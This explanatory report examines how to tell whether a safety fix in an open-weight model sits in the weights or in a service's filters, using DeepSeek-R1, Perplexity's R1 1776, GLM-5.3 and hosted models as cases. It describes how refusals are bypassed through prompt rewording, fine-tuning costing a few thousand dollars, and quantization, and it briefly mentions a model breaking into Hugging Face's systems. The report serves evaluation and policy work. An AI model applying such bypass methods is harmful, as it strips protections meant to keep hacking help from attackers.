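# How to verify that a safety fix in an open-weight AI model changes the weights

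## What a safety fix can change in an open-weight model

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine what it outputs for a given input. A large language model has billions of them, and a few models have trillions. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss are all open-weight models. People often loosely call these models "open source", but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, most of their developers publish the weights and keep the training code and data to themselves. Users of closed models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, never receive the weights and instead send requests to the model through a website, an app or a programming interface.

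Many developers of open-weight models also run them as a service under the same name. When such a developer announces that a model has become safer, the improvement may be in the weights or in the software that surrounds them on the developer's servers. People who download the model don't get improvements made only in that software. The announcement alone rarely makes clear which changed, but measurements can.

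### Weights, fine-tuning and the path of a request

Training adjusts the weights in small steps to bring the model's outputs closer to what its developer wants. The model picks up most of its knowledge in the first and longest stage, which uses enormous amounts of text. Fine-tuning is further training of the finished model on a smaller, selected set of examples. Developers use it to turn a text predictor into an assistant that answers some questions and declines others. People who download the model also use it, for example to improve its grasp of a minority language or its drafting of legal documents. No weights are locked to protect safety behavior, so a later round of fine-tuning can overwrite what an earlier round changed.

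The application layer is everything that a chat service puts around the model's weights, namely the system prompt, filters, monitoring and account rules. When a user types a question, the service first adds the system prompt, a text by the operator that sets out how the model should behave and that the user normally doesn't see. An input filter, often a smaller model trained for this one job, scores the question and may block it. If the question passes, the main model computes a reply from its weights. An output filter then scores the reply and may withhold it. The operator can also watch for patterns of abuse and act on them. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes how Anthropic screens queries for hacking and biological weapons risks and can shut down accounts.

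Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it with a few lines of code. In this report, "bare weights" means the published file run with no application layer. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Z.ai listed request screening, monitoring, and training to reject malicious tasks as protections for its GLM-5.3 model. Screening and monitoring belong to the application layer, so only the training comes with the downloaded file.

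Some developers publish a content filter alongside the weights for others to install. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* rates such tools as trivial to disable but still useful against accidents and unsophisticated misuse, and as a part that other companies can build into their products. A commercial host that runs the published weights may well add its own filters, but another may use different filters or none.

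### Why no one can recall a release

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside evaluation then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares this episode with OpenAI's release of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded more than 3 million times a month from the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. OpenAI could not have reversed that release in the same way, because other people have copies of the model on their own computers.

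Taking a model down from a platform stops many casual users, but it does little to stop anyone who has already stored the file or can find it elsewhere. Altered copies can also stay available. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported that in July 2026 Hugging Face held more than 6,500 models whose tags indicated that someone had removed their safeguards. Hugging Face took down one that its maker had marketed for cyberattacks, but many others stayed up.

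Releasing a corrected version of an open-weight model adds another file but leaves existing copies unchanged. The operator of a closed model can switch every user to the new version overnight, whereas an open-weight update works only if the people running the model choose to adopt it (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*). A hospital or software company probably will, but someone who liked the old behaviour has no reason to. The UK AI Security Institute sees some value in replacement because a safer successor can make a harmful model obsolete sooner, but that presumably depends on the successor being good enough at ordinary work for people to want it.

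A safety claim has to specify a particular published file, because the model's name can also refer to the version before the fix, which may still be in use years later.

### Three places where a fix can act

The application layer is the quickest to change. An operator can rewrite the system prompt or tighten a filter in an afternoon. The change immediately affects every user of the service but does not alter the weights.

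Refusal training changes a model's weights so that it declines certain requests, though it may still be able to fulfil them. *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, reports on nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models to requests for help with terrorism. When the testers kept the technical content of a request the same but gave research as the reason instead of an explicit wish to do harm, the rate of compliance rose from 17% to 42%. The stated reason changed how often the models complied without changing what they were able to do.

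Capability removal also acts on the weights, and is meant to make the model unable to do something rather than make it refuse. The two main methods are unlearning, which trains a finished model to remove specific knowledge, and data filtering, which takes material on a dangerous subject out of the training data before training begins. Tse and colleagues argue for filtering because nobody can reactivate a capability the model never learned. Knowledge is difficult to remove once a model has learned it, and an unlearning method may hide it without removing it. Even a model without any knowledge of a subject may answer questions on it if the user supplies a textbook with the question.

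These two kinds of change can look identical on an ordinary test, because a model gets a low harm score whether it refuses to answer or doesn't know the answer. The difference appears when someone alters the weights, since a little fine-tuning may be enough to undo a refusal, whereas missing knowledge has to be supplied from outside the model.

A safety fix in the weights reaches everyone who downloads the new file, but it may not last, because any of them can train it away. They can also weaken it by accident, since fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) applied nine kinds of modification to 21 open-weight models and scored the results from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more compliant, specific and convincing answers to harmful requests. Every model scored above 0.74 after at least one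 of the modifications. The 21 models included five that researchers had specially hardened against such tampering.

So a claimed fix raises two separate questions: whether it is in the weights at all, and how much modification it survives.

### Locating the fix

The first question calls for four measurements. A tester runs the old weights and the new weights, each with and without the application layer, using the same harmful requests, settings and scoring method.

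In an invented example, a developer reports that harmful compliance on its service (the share of harmful test requests the service fulfills) has fallen from 12% to 3%. Someone then runs the old and new weight files without the rest of the service.

| Harmful compliance (invented figures) | Old weights | New weights |
|---|---|---|
| With the application layer | 12% | 3% |
| Bare weights | 60% | 57% |

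The developer's figure is true for the service, where the fix removes three quarters of the harmful answers. The fix removes only one in twenty when users run the downloaded file.

The bare figure fell by 3 points and the service figure by 9, but this doesn't mean that a third of the gain survives, because the two figures started from very different levels. It is more accurate to estimate how the new weights would have performed behind the old application layer. That layer let through 12 of every 60 harmful answers, or one in five. If it let through the same share of the new model's 57, the service figure would have been 11.4%. On that assumption, the change in the weights accounts for 0.6 of the 9 points, and changes to the application layer account for the other 8.4. A tester with access to the old layer can run this fifth combination directly instead of relying on the assumption.

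The fifth run would also detect a fix in which the developer left the application layer alone and trained the new weights to follow the safety instructions in the system prompt more closely. The weights would have changed, and the new file behind the old layer would score close to 3%, but anyone who ran the file without those instructions would not get the benefit.

The 3-point drop on bare weights, from 60% to 57%, could easily be due to chance. With 500 test requests per run, treated as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is about 3.1 points. A tester would need about 2,200 requests per run for a 3-point drop to equal two standard errors. The 9-point drop on the service is more than five standard errors with 500 requests per run.

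Outsiders can fill in the bottom row of the table themselves if the developer has published both files. For the top row, they can query the current service, but once the developer has retired the old version, they must rely on the developer for the 12% figure.

Even if the bare weights give far fewer harmful answers after a safety fix, the fix may not be the cause. A new version of a model usually differs from the old one in many ways, so the drop may come from other training or from the model becoming worse at the subject in general. The cleanest comparison uses a matched build, a second version of the model trained the same way but without the safety intervention. Any difference between the two builds beyond chance then comes from the intervention. Normally only the developer can make a matched build, because it requires the original data and training code. If the intervention came early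 in training, the matched build can cost as much as the model itself.

### Stating a durability claim

To find out how much a fix survives, testers use a modification test: they fine-tune or otherwise alter the weights and then repeat the evaluation. The modification budget is the data, training steps, computing cost and skill that the test allows. A safety effect is durable if it survives such tests up to a stated budget, so "durable" without a budget is an unfinished sentence. In full, the claim has this form:

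*After any modification of class A costing at most b, the harm score stays below t.*

Let W be the published weights, a(W) the weights after a modification a, and H the harm score. The claim is then that H(a(W)) < t for every a in A with cost(a) ≤ b. Nobody can test it without knowing the set of modifications A, the cost limit b and the harm threshold t.

A is the list of permitted changes. It might include fine-tuning on harmful or harmless examples, merging with another model, or compressing the weights to fit smaller hardware. Casper and colleagues note that safeguards that resist some kinds of tampering can fail against others. If the developer hasn't specified A, it can dismiss any failure by saying it never meant the fix to withstand that kind of change.

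The budget b matters because enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. A claim that a fix withstands fine-tuning on any budget is therefore false, and a claim that leaves the budget unstated can be reinterpreted to fit any result. The unit matters too. Researchers measure budgets in training steps, tokens, computing power or human effort, and a budget that sounds large in one unit may be trivial in another. Casper and colleagues point out that thousands of fine-tuning steps may take an attacker minutes and cost tens of dollars.

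One way to make the budget b concrete is to ask who has the resources to spend it. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users who never touch the weights, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and actors with resources comparable to those of the model's developer. Setting b by the typical user would be a mistake, because a professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download.

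The threshold t is the level of harm that counts as failure, and it is meaningful only for a named test. If the harm score rises from 0.1 to 0.4 after fine-tuning, a developer could say the safeguard mostly held, while a critic could call it a fourfold increase. Setting t in advance determines whether 0.4 counts as a failure.

*TamperBench* comes close to this form, with its nine kinds of modification as A. Hossain and colleagues allowed 40 trials with different settings for each pairing of model and modification, which limits the search but not the resources used in any single trial. They also added a condition to the formula by counting a modification only if the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Without such a limit, a modification could count even if it damaged the model so badly that it agreed to everything and had little practical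 use. With t at 0.74, all 21 models fail.

A fail is more conclusive than a pass. A single modification inside A, within budget, that raises the score to t or above permanently refutes the claim. A pass means that the testers found no such modification in the attempts they made. If they made 40 attempts, a 41st might still have found one.

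## DeepSeek-R1: finding where a restriction sits by running one model in several places

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model with 671 billion parameters that writes out its reasoning before it answers. DeepSeek also offered R1 through an app and a website, where users soon found that it wouldn't discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre or the repression of the Uyghur minority. Some people concluded that the censorship existed only on DeepSeek's servers and that a downloaded copy would answer freely.

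Political censorship isn't a safety fix, but the same comparison between the developer's service and the bare weights can show where it sits.

### Early tests on laptops

A post on the technology blog Interconnected concluded, from a test that took less than an hour, that the censorship of Chinese models happens in the cloud. The author asked DeepSeek's model one question about 1989 and one about Xi Jinping in three places. A copy on a laptop answered both, and DeepSeek's own website refused both. But the laptop was running DeepSeek-V2, an older model, and the post doesn't name the version on the website. On Nebius, a cloud company with no connection to DeepSeek's filters, the model refused the question about 1989 and answered the other in the style of a Chinese state news agency, which suggests that at least some of the censorship was in the weights.

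In the Fortune article *DeepSeek is the hottest new AI chatbot*, Meyer (2025) tested R1 itself. When he asked the app about Tiananmen Square, it began to write an account of the massacre, then deleted it and displayed "Sorry, that's beyond my current scope." The same happened with a question about the Uyghurs. A version running on his MacBook answered both questions. It refused to say whether Xi had done any bad things, but it answered the same question about Donald Trump.

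The version on the MacBook was not R1 either, because the full model is far too large for a laptop. Meyer used a distilled model, a much smaller Qwen or Llama model that DeepSeek had trained further on R1's output. Because his comparison changed the model as well as where it ran, it can't establish what R1's own weights do.

The deleted answers are good evidence of a restriction in the app, because only software outside the weights can withdraw text that a model has already produced. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, examined that software in March 2025 by recording the traffic between DeepSeek's website and a browser. The website was running DeepSeek-V3, the company's general-purpose model. They asked 80 questions in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, five times each, and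 the service blocked 88 of the 240 versions at least once. Questions blocked before the model had written anything were blocked in all five runs. Blocks during a reply were much less consistent across runs, presumably because the model words its reply differently each time. DeepSeek's server marked these replies as stopped by a content filter, often after the browser had received nearly the whole reply.

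Ablove and colleagues also recorded 36 replies from DeepSeek that lacked this mark and began "I am sorry, I cannot answer that question." The model had generated these refusals itself. The same sentence appears when people run DeepSeek's weights elsewhere.

### R1 without DeepSeek's filters

The most detailed study of the weights is *R1dacted*, by Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025). They wanted questions that R1 refuses and other models answer, since a refusal that every model shares is more likely to come from ordinary safety training. An existing collection of 1,156 questions on sensitive Chinese topics was unsuitable because OpenAI's o3-mini-high refused about 83% of them, and many were harmful requests with a Chinese theme.

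So the researchers built their own collection of questions. They took topics from 1,965 articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet and sorted them into 96 categories. GPT-4o wrote 1,164 questions on these topics, and the researchers drew many more from posts on Reddit and Twitter. They then discarded every question that any of three comparison models (o3-mini-high, GPT-4o and Llama-3-8B-Instruct) flagged as unsafe. They put the remaining questions to R1 and kept the ones it censored, about 10,030 in English.

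R1's censorship rate on this collection is therefore 100% by construction. To get a more informative figure, Naseh and colleagues had another model write 30 new questions for each category, without selecting them by R1's response. R1 censored every question in 66 of the 96 categories, and more than 90% of the questions in 86 of them. The lowest rate was 67%, for the Great Leap Forward. They report no results from the comparison models on these questions, so these rates don't show how often R1 alone censors a topic.

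R1 rarely refused outright. In 97% of the original 10,030 cases, it skipped its usual reasoning and produced a stock passage praising Chinese policy, so a test that searched only for phrases such as "I cannot answer" would have missed nearly all of them. But R1 showed no censorship when the researchers asked it to summarize or translate articles on the same subjects.

*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the security company CrowdStrike, reports a separate test of the full R1 weights. CrowdStrike asked for code on behalf of various organizations and sent each prompt five times. R1 refused 45% of the requests made on behalf of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, while Western models almost always complied. In some of these cases, R1 wrote a detailed plan for the code in its reasoning and then declined to write the code. These refusals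 came from the weights, because the test used neither DeepSeek's app nor any other outside filter.

A restriction in the weights can also be stronger in one language than in another, so testing only in English can miss most of it. Naseh and colleagues had GPT-4o translate the 10,030 questions, and R1 censored 99.6% of them in Chinese, 81.3% in Korean and 61.2% in Farsi. The English figure of 100% isn't comparable, because the researchers selected the questions by R1's answers in English. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found a proportionally wider gap in Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In Chinese, its answers agreed with about 26% of the Communist Party talking points in the test, compared with 7% in English.

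### Smaller models with R1's name

Naseh and colleagues put the same English questions to several related models.

| Model | Censored answers to the 10,030 questions |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% (by selection) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 13.4% |
| Six distilled R1 models | 0.15% to 0.30% |
| QwQ-32B, from Alibaba | 0.13% |

QwQ-32B was close to the opposite of R1, with nearly all of its censorship in the application layer. The downloaded model refused only 13 questions, but the version on Alibaba's website was much stricter.

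The low figures for the distilled models fit Meyer's experience on his laptop. DeepSeek made these models with about 800,000 training examples, and Naseh and colleagues think these may have included a few censored answers. It wouldn't have taken many more to pass the behavior on. When they added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to a set of 1,000 training examples, the resulting model gave censored answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. Its scores on mathematics and science tests barely changed, so ordinary benchmarks would not have revealed the restriction.

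Two studies got very different results from the 70-billion-parameter distilled R1. Naseh and colleagues measured a censorship rate of 0.15%. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, found that the model refused requests on Taiwan, Tibet, human rights, the Chinese political system and other subjects sensitive to the Communist Party. They built a program that searches for topics a model refuses and uses each one it finds to look for more. The two groups asked different questions, and Rager and colleagues counted a topic as refused if the model declined at least half of the requests about it. These differences may explain part of the disagreement, but the way each group ran the model could matter too.

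### Other differences between settings

One such difference is the chat template, the fixed markers a program adds to separate the user's words from the model's. For the original R1, DeepSeek recommended a template that starts every reply with written reasoning. It dropped that requirement for R1-0528, a May 2025 update, according to NVIDIA's page for the model. R1's censored answers usually contain no reasoning, so two testers using different templates may well measure different refusal rates from identical weights.

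Hidden instructions are another possible cause of the censorship. DeepSeek said in a notice, copied into the Chinese forum thread *DeepSeek官方刚在X上分享了DeepSeek-R1最佳实践*, that its app and website ran the original R1 without a system prompt. If so, a system prompt can't explain the censorship there. But with web search on, the service inserted search results into the prompt, which a plain local copy doesn't do. Other hosts may add their own prompts or filters, or run something other than the published weights. Outsiders can use statistical tests to check whether a host is running the published weights.

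Chance alone can also produce a difference. Language models normally choose each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. DeepSeek recommends 0.6 for R1, which is high enough that the model can answer a question on one try and refuse it on the next. In the study by Ablove and colleagues, when the model itself refused a question, it did so in only three of five runs on average. At that rate, asking once in an app and once on a laptop would give different outcomes nearly half the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48%), even with identical weights and no filter.

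A comparison avoids these problems if it uses the same full-size weights, template, temperature and system prompt in both places and repeats each question several times. Meyer's laptop test met none of these conditions, except perhaps by chance. CrowdStrike's test came much closer. CrowdStrike also ran the weights directly, so it could show that they contained a restriction without comparing them with the app.

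### R1 1776: a claim to have changed the weights

Naseh and colleagues obtained full answers to 97.86% of the 10,030 questions by changing only the prompt, so the restriction had not removed the information from R1. DeepSeek's restriction resembles safety fixes that train a model to refuse rather than those that remove a capability.

The American company Perplexity fine-tuned R1 to remove the restriction and published the new weights as R1 1776. Naseh and colleagues report that the training data contained 40,000 prompts on about 300 censored topics. The model's download page, Perplexity's *R1 1776*, describes a test with more than 1,000 sensitive questions in several languages, in which people and language models judged whether the replies were evasive. It also reports that the model did as well as R1 on mathematics and reasoning. Perplexity wanted fewer refusals, while a safety fix usually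 aims for more. But its claim is also about the weights, and anyone can test it because both the old and new weights are public.

Naseh and colleagues sent all 10,030 questions to R1 1776 through Perplexity's API and found no censored answers. On a sample of 600 questions, they also asked two OpenAI models to judge whether R1 1776 or the original R1 with the altered prompt gave the more accurate reply. One judge preferred R1's reply in 62.5% of cases and the other in 58%. In one example, R1 1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests. The judges' preferences suggest a loss of accuracy that a mathematics benchmark wouldn't detect, but they aren't checked error rates.

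That test went through Perplexity's service, so it didn't establish how a downloaded copy would behave. Rager and colleagues tested a 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776 both at its original precision and with each weight stored in 8 bits. This kind of compression, called quantization, is often used to save memory and computation. The 8-bit copy refused ten groups of politically sensitive topics, and the uncompressed model refused none of them. When asked about Tiananmen Square, the 8-bit copy skipped its reasoning and gave DeepSeek's old refusal, "I am sorry, I cannot answer that question."

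A Perplexity engineer confirmed to the researchers that the company had evaluated the uncompressed model but was serving the 8-bit one to customers. The company had fixed this by April 8, 2025. Naseh and colleagues may have found no censorship because they ran their test after that date, or because they tested the larger model.

Quantization brought the refusals back, even though it involves no training data and isn't aimed at any subject. Perplexity's change to the 70-billion-parameter model was therefore in the published weights, but it didn't survive a modification that takes very little effort. Someone who downloaded that model and compressed it to fit a smaller machine could have restored the censorship without meaning to.

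## GLM-5.3: layered safeguards before and after the weights were released

Z.ai, a Beijing company, described its safeguards for GLM-5.3 in advance, whereas DeepSeek never announced the restriction in R1 and outsiders had to work out where it was. Z.ai announced the model on August 14, 2026, and warned that it was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The company therefore held back the weights for two weeks, which it planned to spend testing and strengthening its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, told reporters that, to the researcher's knowledge, no Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

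Z.ai named request screening, monitoring and training the model to reject malicious tasks as protections. Of these three, only the training comes with the downloaded file. A fourth protection would reserve the most sensitive functions for verified users.

### The four protections

Some developers publish their request screening as a separate filter for others to install. Z.ai's Hugging Face page for the model, *GLM-5.3*, has only benchmark scores and instructions for running the model, with no mention of Z.ai's request screening or any other safeguard.

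Monitoring probably matters more for hacking than for most subjects, because a single step looks the same whether a defender or an attacker takes it. Both may ask a model to find a flaw and then prove that it is exploitable. An operator who can follow the whole job, including whose system the model is working on, has a better chance of telling them apart. Z.ai can do that on its own service, and a company running its own copy can monitor its employees, but an attacker running a copy has no reason to monitor how it is used.

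It is less clear whether verified access depended on the weights. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* describes a "trusted access" program that at first limited the most sensitive cybersecurity functions to selected partners and verified users. If the public model has those functions, the limit was an account rule and stopped protecting anything once the weights were released. Z.ai could instead have removed those capabilities from the public weights, but later test results give no sign of that. The US government's testers at CAISI got a higher score from GLM-5.3 on an exploit-building benchmark than Z.ai had reported.

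The two-week delay may still have done some good regardless of any safeguard in the weights, because any flaw that a security partner found and fixed in that time stays fixed. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes Z.ai's approach as temporary guardrails. It contrasts this with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organizations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting flaws.

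### Did the weights change during the delay?

Outsiders can't compare the weights from before and after the two weeks, because only Z.ai has the August 14 version. The model's page gives no refusal rate for either version, and at least one of the benchmark scores on it dates from August 14, before the hardening.

The next best comparison is with GLM-5.2, the previous model, whose weights are public. According to Z.ai, GLM-5.3 has the same base model and all its gains come from post-training, the stage after a model has learned from its main body of text, so GLM-5.2 is a closer comparison than an unrelated model. GLM-5.2 still isn't a matched build, because Z.ai changed both the model's abilities and its refusals during post-training. Axios reports that the company let the model practice cyber tasks in controlled environments, and Z.ai's page adds that the resulting skill grew faster than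 expected.

Results for GLM-5.2's safeguards were mixed. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the model refused none of the offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks set by the nonprofit SaferAI. In a summary of CAISI's assessment, NIST (2026), the agency that houses CAISI, described GLM-5.2 as potentially more robust against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) than other Chinese open-weight models. Both results can be right, because a model may keep refusing openly harmful requests but complete hacking exercises without objecting.

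### How capable the released model is

Most outside testing after the release measured GLM-5.3's capabilities rather than its refusals. The results differ widely even on a single benchmark, ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw) for known bugs in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) compares CAISI's September 17 assessment with Anthropic's September 29 analysis, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). The table adds Z.ai's own figures.

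| Tester | What counts as success | GLM-5.3 | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Partial credit, three rounds combined | 54.4% | GLM-5.2: 24.4% |
| CAISI | Partial credit, best of three attempts | 61.1% | Best US score: 100% |
| Anthropic | Complete exploits, every attempt counted | 12% (50 of 410) | Claude Mythos Preview: 14% (56 of 410) |

GLM-5.3 looks far behind in CAISI's row and almost level in Anthropic's, partly because the two used different baselines. Anthropic compared it with Claude Mythos Preview, which it had announced five months earlier, while CAISI used the best US score it had. CAISI put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the leading US models on a combined measure, which fits both rows reasonably well. The six-exploit difference in Anthropic's row is small enough to be chance.

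Two later assessments also found GLM-5.3 capable at cyberattack tasks. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that, in tests by the security company Irregular, the model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that Japan's AI Safety Institute found the model's ability to develop exploits was more than twice that of its predecessor. This finding agrees with Z.ai's own figures.

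These scores are indirect evidence about safeguards, because a model that refuses a task fails it. GLM-5.3 therefore can't have refused most of the exploit-building tasks it was given. Although it was trained to reject malicious tasks, it evidently still does a lot of offensive security work when the request is presented as a technical exercise. That may be deliberate, since defenders make the same requests.

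### Testing the refusals

Fasano and colleagues also tested the refusals directly and got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests. Vonk reports that they used three methods and ran each 50 times.

Changing only the wording of the prompt succeeded in 64% of runs, the lowest rate of the three methods. The second method succeeded in 92% of runs, but it needed more control over how the model runs than a hosted service has to give its users. The third method altered the weights, and the model then complied in every run. With only 50 runs per method, the true rate for the first could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 76%, and the gap between 92% and 100% is only four runs. The ordering still makes sense, because each method gives the tester more control over the model than the one before.

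The run with altered weights can't have involved Z.ai's screening or monitoring, since Z.ai doesn't serve Anthropic's altered copy. Anyone could try the prompt-only method on Z.ai's hosted service, though, where a filter might catch the request or an operator might notice the pattern later. A rate measured on the weights alone doesn't predict the rate there, which could be much lower, or about the same if the filters are poor.

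GLM-5.3 refused more than 90% of clearly harmful requests before the alteration and between 2% and 12% afterwards. Anthropic's work took about 2,200 GPU hours (one GPU hour is an hour's use of one of the processors that run AI models) and cost roughly $4,400. The company estimated that an experienced team would need about 600 GPU hours, or $1,200.

So Z.ai's refusal training was in the published weights, but $4,400 was enough to overcome it. The altered model did no worse on science questions, which suggests the change hadn't damaged it in general. But a science test might well miss a loss of hacking skill, the ability that matters here.

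Altering GLM-5.3 costs little for a model of its size. It has 753 billion parameters, so the person altering it must rent or own data-center hardware. But one person can publish an altered version for everyone else to use, and according to Vonk, altered versions were online within days of the release.

Anthropic's analysis describes GLM-5.3 as released "without meaningful safeguards". That is about right for an attacker who has a few thousand dollars, or who is just willing to reword a prompt. It is too strong for someone who openly asks for help with an attack and gives up when the model refuses, because Z.ai trained those refusals into the released weights.

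Fasano and colleagues report that the attacks didn't succeed against safeguarded Claude models, but this doesn't show that Claude's weights refuse more reliably than GLM-5.3's. Vonk's account shows that only the prompt-only method allowed a real comparison, because Anthropic's programming interface doesn't allow the other two. Even with that method, Claude had its application layer, which a copy of GLM-5.3 running on someone else's hardware lacks. The result is useful for judging what an attacker can get from each company. To test the weights themselves, Anthropic would have to run the same prompts on Claude with every outside filter off.

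### Switching off the application layer

The same problem affects tests of capability. When SaferAI tried to run its hacking benchmark on Claude Opus 4.7, the model refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish. If SaferAI had counted each refusal as a failure, Claude would have looked incapable, and a reader might have concluded that the open-weight model was better at hacking.

The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI jointly assessed Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026). They ran the US closed models with system-level safeguards, the protections in the application layer, switched off. Without these safeguards, a closed model is in much the same position as a downloaded one, so a difference in score better reflects the weights. According to Vonk, CAISI and Anthropic also switched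 off the safeguards on US models when they compared them with GLM-5.3.

Switching off the filters leaves any refusal training in place, so a closed model may still decline a task it could do. The testers also need the developer's cooperation, because nobody else can turn off a filter on the developer's servers. A government institute can get that cooperation more easily than a small nonprofit.

Published comparisons don't always separate these layers. In Z.ai's own table, GLM-5.3 scores 84.5 on CyberGym, which tests how well a model finds vulnerabilities, and Anthropic's Fable 5 "w/ fallback" scores 83.8. The label presumably means that another model took over when Fable 5's safeguards blocked a request. If so, 83.8 is the score of Anthropic's whole service, and Fable 5's weights alone might have scored higher.

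Testing models with their safeguards off is the right way to compare what they can do, but not the risks of releasing them. The public gets the bare weights of Kimi K3 but can't use a US closed model without its filters. A comparison of risk therefore has to compare the open-weight model without filters to the closed model with them. Moonshot later tried to reduce what the weights themselves can do by removing training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

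### The dispute over releasing the weights

Z.ai justified the release in its launch post, quoted in *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026), by arguing that such abilities let defenders find weaknesses earlier and fix them faster, though it admitted "clear dual-use risks". Alongside the model, it launched OpenVuln, a service that uses GLM-5.3 to scan code for vulnerabilities. Guillermo Rauch, who runs the web-hosting company Vercel, said his engineers had tried the model for finding bugs and that he expected its low cost to help defensive work. Hugging Face had already used an earlier GLM model to secure its systems after an unreleased OpenAI model broke into them in July.

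SaferAI's trouble with Claude somewhat supports this case. If a safety nonprofit can't get a closed model to complete a hacking benchmark, a small company trying to prove that a bug in its own product is dangerous may have the same difficulty. Developers can grant exceptions to users they have checked, but those users must apply and be accepted. Anyone, including an attacker, can use an open-weight model without applying.

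Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 can help defenders too. They disagree with Z.ai about the safeguards and, it seems, about timing. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before attackers had a comparable model. Z.ai also gave selected partners early access, but for a much shorter time, two weeks. How much the difference matters depends on how quickly the owners of vulnerable software install fixes, and many take longer than two weeks.

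Andrew Ng, the computer scientist who founded DeepLearning.AI, has long defended open weights. In the 2024 debate over a California AI bill, he argued that lawmakers should regulate harmful applications of AI rather than the underlying models. That makes whoever builds a product on the model responsible for its safety. This works well for a bank or a hospital, which answers to customers and regulators, but it is less convincing for hacking, where the person who chooses the application may be the attacker.

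A column in Lawfare also plays down guardrails, but from a more pessimistic premise. It calls keeping dangerous models away from bad actors an unwinnable battle and urges governments to concentrate on securing their own and private systems. On that view, weak safeguards in one model matter less because similar models are coming anyway. But a safeguard that delays misuse by a few months still gives people time to secure those systems.

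Anthropic and Z.ai both have money at stake. Anthropic doesn't publish its weights, and GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor to the models it sells. Vonk points out that Anthropic's analysis ends by asking governments to test GLM-5.3's successors, which could be both sincere and commercially convenient. Z.ai's shares rose more than 2,000% between their January listing and late June as investors responded to GLM-5.2, according to KrASIA. These interests are a reason to check each company's figures. Because GLM-5.3's weights are public, anyone with enough hardware can repeat Anthropic's tests on it, but Anthropic's claims about Claude with the safeguards off are much harder to verify.

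### Counting the altered copies

Stokel-Walker counted more than 6,500 models on Hugging Face with tags for removed safeguards, which shows that altering open-weight models is routine. The count is less useful as a measure of danger. Uploaders write the tags themselves, so the tags don't show that the removal worked. Many uploads can come from one original, and a small model that knows little about hacking counts as much as GLM-5.3. The count also doesn't measure how many people use the models, and it leaves out copies that people keep to themselves or share elsewhere.

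Hugging Face lists about 410,000 downloads of GLM-5.3 in a month, 3 fine-tuned versions, and 37 quantized (compressed) versions. Most people who made the quantized versions probably just wanted a smaller file. But compression brought back the refusals that Perplexity had trained out of its 70-billion-parameter model, and it might weaken refusals in another model. Tests of Z.ai's original file don't establish how the 37 quantized versions behave.

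## Llama models on commercial hosts: checking that a service runs the published weights

Large open-weight models need a lot of hardware. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) note in *Ventor-QTest* that the deployment guide for Kimi K2 calls for at least 16 GPUs in one standard configuration. Many evaluators therefore send their questions to a host, a company that runs published weights on its own machines and sells access to the model.

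A safety score measured on a hosted service applies to the published weights only if the host runs them unaltered and adds nothing that affects the answers. Perplexity's service did not meet this condition while it ran a compressed version of R1 1776. Safety wrappers also differ between hosts, as Li, He and colleagues (2026) note in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*. The model name on a host's price list doesn't prove that the service meets the condition, because the host chooses the name.

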